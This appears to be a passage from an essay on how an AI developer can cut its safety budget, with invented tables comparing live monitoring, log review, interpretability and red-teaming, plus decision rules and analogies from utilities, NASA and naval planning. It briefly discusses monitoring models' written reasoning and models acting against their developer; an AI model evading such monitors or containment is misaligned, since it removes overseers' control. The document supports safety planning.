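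For AI, a reasonable compromise is to protect a function instead of a method. A developer could promise that someone will review every serious alert within an hour, and let the safety lead find the most efficient way to do it. The developer should state the minimum staff and compute needed, and someone not funded by the safety budget should review the promise after each major model release. Before removing the protection, the developer should have to show that the function is unnecessary or that something else now performs it.

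### When the budget cannot meet the limit

If the best portfolio leaves too much risk, the developer can increase the budget, limit the release or withhold the model. For example, a developer might tolerate at most $20 million of misuse risk a year.

| Option | Remaining risk per year | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone with current safeguards | $35 million | None |
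| Release to everyone and hire more investigators | $18 million | $10 million |
| Release only to vetted customers | $8 million | $25 million in lost profit |
| No release | Almost none from customers | $60 million in lost profit |

The first option breaks the limit, and hiring investigators is the cheapest way to meet it. But if finding and training them takes six months, the developer should serve only vetted customers until they are ready, which would forgo about $12.5 million in profit. With more money, a developer can get chips fairly quickly but often can't hire experienced staff in time for a release.

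The Public Advocates Office wants utilities to count the risk that communities face while they wait for a slow measure, such as burying a power line. Delays matter more for AI than for power lines. If a developer replaces its models every year, a safeguard that takes nine months to build protects each model's users for only three months unless it also works on the next model. A weaker safeguard that is ready at launch may remove more risk.

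Dam owners already limit their use of dams they can't make safe immediately. In 2007 the Army Corps lowered Lake Cumberland in Kentucky because water was seeping through the foundations of Wolf Creek Dam, and kept it low for about six years during repairs. The region lost some hydropower and recreation, but a failure would have released less water. Edison's dam safety measures include outlets for lowering reservoirs, and it lists removing a dam as another option.

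A developer can similarly restrict a model to vetted customers, switch off its most dangerous features or limit how long it works without supervision. Filters alone might not reduce a model's exposure to attackers as much as Anterola and colleagues think necessary, so access limits could be the most effective safeguard on a small safety budget. But vetting also takes staff time, and attackers can get around it by stealing a customer's account.

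A model withheld from customers still poses a risk when its developer uses it. If the main danger is that the model acts against the developer's wishes, employees may have to stop using it too, or the developer may have to pause training it until containment improves.

Anthropic's argument about careless competitors has some merit here, because withholding a model prevents less harm than the table suggests if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one. But every developer can make the same argument, and a limit that a developer drops whenever a competitor ignores it does little to protect the people at risk. A developer that relies on the argument should publish how much harm it estimates a pause would prevent and what it would need from competitors or governments before pausing.

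Someone also has to decide who pays if a risk within the agreed limit causes harm. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance wants every proposal in California to include an explanation of how a utility could recover its losses in that case. For AI, a regulator that approved a limit might seem to excuse the developer from paying the victims. Keeping the developer liable would preserve its reason to reduce risk further when doing so is cheap.

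## A worked 15 percent cut

The safety lead from the opening example learned in December that next year's budget would have 15 percent less compute and 15 percent fewer people. The developer and its figures are fictional. It has 100 units of compute and 70 people for safety work, divided among six activities.

| Activity (all figures invented) | Compute | Staff | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
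| Required evaluations | 10 | 10 | Protected, not scored |
| Extra evaluations | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Red-teaming | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Live monitoring | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Later review of logs | 15 | 8 | 12 alone, 4 beside live monitoring |
| Interpretability | 20 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 57 |

The required evaluations are a legal obligation, so they can't be cut. The scores for extra evaluations and interpretability include the value of the decisions they improve. Log review would remove 12 units of risk by itself, but live monitoring already removes 8 of those. The safety lead has to keep each activity in full or drop it.

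Suppose that the risk would be 100 units a year with only the required evaluations. The baseline risk, with everything funded, is then 43.

### A cut to compute alone

If the company cuts only compute, the safety lead must free 15 units, which leaves 85 units and all 70 people.

| Dropped | Compute freed | Risk removed, adding standalone figures | Risk removed, counting the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
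| Interpretability | 20 | 57 | 49 |
| Log review | 15 | 53 | 53 |
| Extra evaluations and red-teaming | 15 | 50 | 42 |
| Live monitoring | 40 | 35 | 35 |

Dropping log review gives the best available result, with 53 units of risk removed and a residual risk of 47. Dropping interpretability would leave only 49 units removed. It looks like the better cut when the standalone figures are added, because they total 57, but that total counts twice the 8 units that both live monitoring and log review remove.

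This choice is fairly safe. Log review would have to remove more than 8 units alongside live monitoring, twice the estimate, to justify cutting interpretability instead. Cutting interpretability would also be the better choice if live monitoring were out of service for more than half the year, since log review is worth more during outages. The eight log reviewers also keep their jobs in this case and can help another team.

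### A cut to both

If the company cuts both resources, the safety lead has 85 units of compute and 59.5 people. Dropping log review still frees enough compute but only 8 of the 10.5 people needed, so the lead has to cut something else as well, or instead.

| Dropped | Compute freed | People freed | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20 | 22 | 49 |
| Log review and extra evaluations | 25 | 16 | 47 |
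| Log review and red-teaming | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Extra evaluations and red-teaming | 15 | 20 | 42 |

Dropping live monitoring alone would not be enough either, because it frees only 10 people, and dropping anything else with it leaves a plan that removes at most 29 units. The best choice is now to drop interpretability, which beats the next-best plan by 2 units. Dropping log review and extra evaluations instead would remove 39 units plus whatever interpretability is worth, so that plan becomes better if interpretability is worth more than 10 units.

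Staff is the binding resource here. If the company restored all the compute but none of the staff, the best plan would still remove only 49 units of risk, whereas restoring all the staff but none of the compute would raise that to 53. Restoring just 2.5 people would also achieve 53, because the company would then need to drop only log review. Cutting 8 people therefore loses 4 units of risk reduction, and cutting 10.5 loses 8. The executives may have chosen 15 percent for both resources only because it was simple, so the safety lead should show them these figures before dropping anything.

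### Which estimates could change the choice

A lead of 2 units means little if the estimates could be wrong by more than that. *Sensitivity analysis* tests how far a result depends on its assumptions. One form finds the *switching value*, which HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) defines as the value at which an option stops being worth its cost. In the Treasury's example, a project with an initial investment of £2 million remains worthwhile until that figure reaches £2.58 million.

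The safety lead can do the same when choosing between plans, by changing one estimate at a time until another plan becomes better than dropping interpretability.

| Estimate | Figure used | Another plan is better if it is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | Above 10 | +25% |
| Extra evaluations | 6 | Below 4 | −33% |
| Log review beside live monitoring | 4 | Below 2 | −50% |
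| Red-teaming | 9 | Below 4 | −56% |
| Live monitoring | 30 | Below 10 | −67% |

Nobody can estimate the value of interpretability to within 25 percent. Smaller errors in two estimates at once are enough to make the two leading plans tie, which happens if interpretability is worth 9 and extra evaluations are worth 5.

With dozens of activities, such a table would miss many combinations. *RPM* (Mild, Liesiö and Salo, 2005) describes a more systematic method for choosing projects when information is incomplete. It finds every portfolio that could be best and gives each project a "core index", which shows whether to accept it, reject it or find out more. In the fictional case, if only the value of interpretability is uncertain, two portfolios could be best. Both contain live monitoring and red-teaming, so the safety lead can keep those and should spend any further time refining the scores for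 interpretability, extra evaluations and log review.

### Minimax regret

Suppose that after more work the safety lead can say only that interpretability is worth between 0 and 30. One way to choose without probabilities is *minimax regret*. The lead works out how far each plan would fall short of the best plan at each possible value, then picks the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest.

| Value of interpretability | Risk removed if it is dropped | Risk removed if log review and extra evaluations are dropped | Regret from dropping interpretability | Regret from dropping the other two |
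|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 39 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 49 | 47 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 49 | 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 49 | 69 | 20 | 0 |

Dropping interpretability could forfeit up to 20 units, while keeping it could forfeit at most 10. Minimax regret therefore favours keeping it, although the best estimate favours dropping it. If the safety lead instead uses another cautious rule and compares only the worst totals, dropping it is better, because that guarantees 49 units rather than 39.

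The result also depends on the top of the range. If the highest plausible value were 15 instead of 30, the worst regret from dropping interpretability would be 5, and the rule would select the plan that drops it. The two plans tie when the top of the range is 20. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, argue more generally that the rule avoids arbitrary probabilities but often replaces them with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

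Adding an option can also change the choice even if nobody picks the new option. Suppose someone proposes dropping interpretability and extra evaluations to free resources for a larger monitor of models' written reasoning. If models keep writing down their reasoning, interpretability is worth nothing and this plan removes 62 units. If they stop, interpretability is worth 30 units and the plan removes only 43.

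| Plan | Regret if interpretability is worth 0 | Regret if it is worth 30 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop interpretability | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Drop log review and extra evaluations | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Expand the reasoning monitor | 0 | 26 | 26 |

Under the rule, interpretability is now dropped. The rule rejects the reasoning monitor, but proposing the monitor has reversed the choice between the other two plans. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for infrastructure contracts could exploit this effect, and so could teams competing for a safety budget.

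Britain's grid planners have used the rule, which they call "least worst regret", to choose network upgrades. In *CSNP*, a report for NESO, which plans the country's energy system, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on 32 combinations of five upgrades in four future scenarios. The rule selected all five upgrades. When the researchers raised the cost of that combination by 0.04 percent in a single scenario, the rule left one of them out.

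They recommended assigning probabilities to the scenarios and testing a wide range of values. After the small cost change, the four-upgrade plan had the lowest expected cost in 57 percent of the combinations of probabilities they tried. This doesn't mean the plan has a 57 percent chance of being right, because implausible combinations count as much as plausible ones. But it does show that the choice is close, which the regret rule does not. NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) uses cost-benefit analysis for the final choice of network design and tests it under different assumptions.

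If interpretability will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, keeping it is better when the chance of 30 is above one in three. The original estimate of 8 implies a chance of about 27 percent. Using probabilities makes the dispute more specific for the safety lead, because people who disagree about the cut can argue about whether the chance is nearer a quarter or a half, and say what evidence would change their minds.

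### What the table leaves out

The largest omission is partial cuts. A monitor with gaps may be nearly useless, but a research team can often keep working after losing a few people. Suppose the safety lead drops log review and removes 2.5 of the 22 interpretability posts, which meets both limits exactly. If the team's value falls in proportion, by 11 percent, the plan removes about 52 units, 3 more than the best plan that cuts only whole activities. Even if losing those posts halved the team's value, the plan would still match the 49 units removed by the plan that closes the team.

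With the trimmed plan, the argument about interpretability also matters less. If interpretability is worth nothing, the plan removes 45 units, 4 fewer than closing the team. If it is worth 30, the plan removes about 72, more than any other plan considered. Its worst regret is therefore 4 units. The safety lead should look for a compromise like this before spending weeks on a better estimate.

The table also leaves out the time needed to rebuild a disbanded team. If the company restores the full budget after one year, log review and extra evaluations can restart at once because their tools still exist, but a new interpretability team would take time to hire and train. Closing the team gained 2 units during that year compared with dropping the other two activities. The team is worth 8 units a year, so three months without a working team after the cut ends would cancel that gain. If the cut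 lasts two years, the gain is 4 units, and it would take six months of rebuilding to cancel it. Closing a team is therefore easier to justify when the cut is likely to be permanent.

The US Navy faced this problem when it expected several years without a new submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared letting the design workforce shrink and rebuilding it later with paying for more designers than the remaining work required. Keeping the extra designers was cheaper. Under the study's main assumptions, the shipyard Electric Boat would minimise its costs by keeping at least about 800 designers and engineers through the gap, and Newport News by keeping about 1,050.

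The drawback was that the designers needed work that would preserve their skills. Schank and colleagues suggested improving the existing submarines or designing ones that the Navy might never build, but doubted this would be as good as real work on a new class. An AI developer that kept a small core of interpretability researchers would have a similar problem. In the fictional case, closing the team leaves room in the reduced budget for 11.5 people and 5 units of compute. The company could keep 11 of the researchers, but each would have half as much compute as before.

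Rebuilding a workforce can take years. According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the federal office that oversees nuclear clean-up shrank from 1,272 people to 856 in two years. The office had earlier estimated that it needed 1,515, and it planned to hire about 174 in 2026. At that rate it would take nearly four years to reach 1,515 even if nobody else left, although the office is reconsidering how many people it needs. New hires in two of its key oversight roles also need a year or more of training, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026).

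Most of the people who left in 2025 took a deferred resignation offer, and almost half of those who left were in jobs that GAO considers critical. A company that relies on voluntary departures has the same problem, because it doesn't choose who leaves. In the fictional case, ten people run live monitoring, which removes 30 units of risk. If three of them accept a buyout, the company may meet its staff target but lose far more protection than the table predicts.

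Finally, the table leaves out changes during the year and assumes that the cut starts in January. If the safety lead waits until April, the team has nine months to make a full year's savings, so it must free 20 units of compute instead of 15. Dropping log review would then not free enough by itself, even if the company had cut only compute. Dropping interpretability frees exactly 20, so the delay alone would make it the best single activity to drop. If the team must also save the full year's amount on staff, it must release 14 people instead of 10.5.

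The scores can also change. A new model might write down less of its reasoning, which would make interpretability more valuable, or a new attack might get past live monitoring but show up in the logs. The safety lead should recalculate the table after each major model release and serious incident. This takes little time if the original calculation is in a spreadsheet that someone else can use.

### The record of the cut

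A year later, the people who made the cut may have left, and perhaps nobody will remember which assumptions made it acceptable. NASA's risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, address this by treating many budget and schedule decisions as decisions to accept risk. Cancelling a promised test counts as one, even if the manager doesn't call it that. The manager has to sign a record of the reasons and assumptions, and set a date to review them. An independent technical authority then has to agree that the case is sound, that the manager has the power to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If the authority disagrees, the decision goes up a level.

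NASA also requires consent on behalf of the people who bear the risk. Astronauts' representatives and managers consent for them, and the head of the agency consents for the general public. An AI company has no official who can consent for the public, but it can at least publish a summary and have someone outside the safety budget sign the record.

NASA managers must also track the total risk they have accepted. If the fictional developer accepts another 5 units of risk in each of three successive budgets, its residual risk rises by about a third, from 43 to 58, even though each increase looks modest. Each new record should therefore include the running total as well as the latest increase.

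The record also has to preserve enough knowledge to restart the work. Fox News reported that the refurbishment of American nuclear warheads stalled for more than a year, partly because the government had forgotten how to make a material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had left. A developer that drops log review should keep the logs, the search tools and the reviewers' instructions, so that a new team can restart the review and check the months that were missed.

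For the trimmed plan, the record could fit on half a page.

| Entry | Fictional example |
|---|---|
| What the company dropped | Routine log review (15 units of compute, 8 people) and 2.5 interpretability posts. The company keeps the logs for two years. |
| Residual risk accepted | About 48 units a year, up from 43. This assumes that log review adds only 4 units beside live monitoring, and that interpretability loses 11 percent of its value. |
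| Who accepted it | The chief executive, on 18 December. The head of internal audit, whose pay does not come from the safety budget, checked the case and agreed. |
| What would restore the work | Log review restarts if live monitoring is down for more than a week or misses a serious attack that the logs recorded. The interpretability posts return if the next model's written reasoning becomes less informative. The chief executive reviews both by 1 July, and has set aside the compute and staff to restart log review within a month. |
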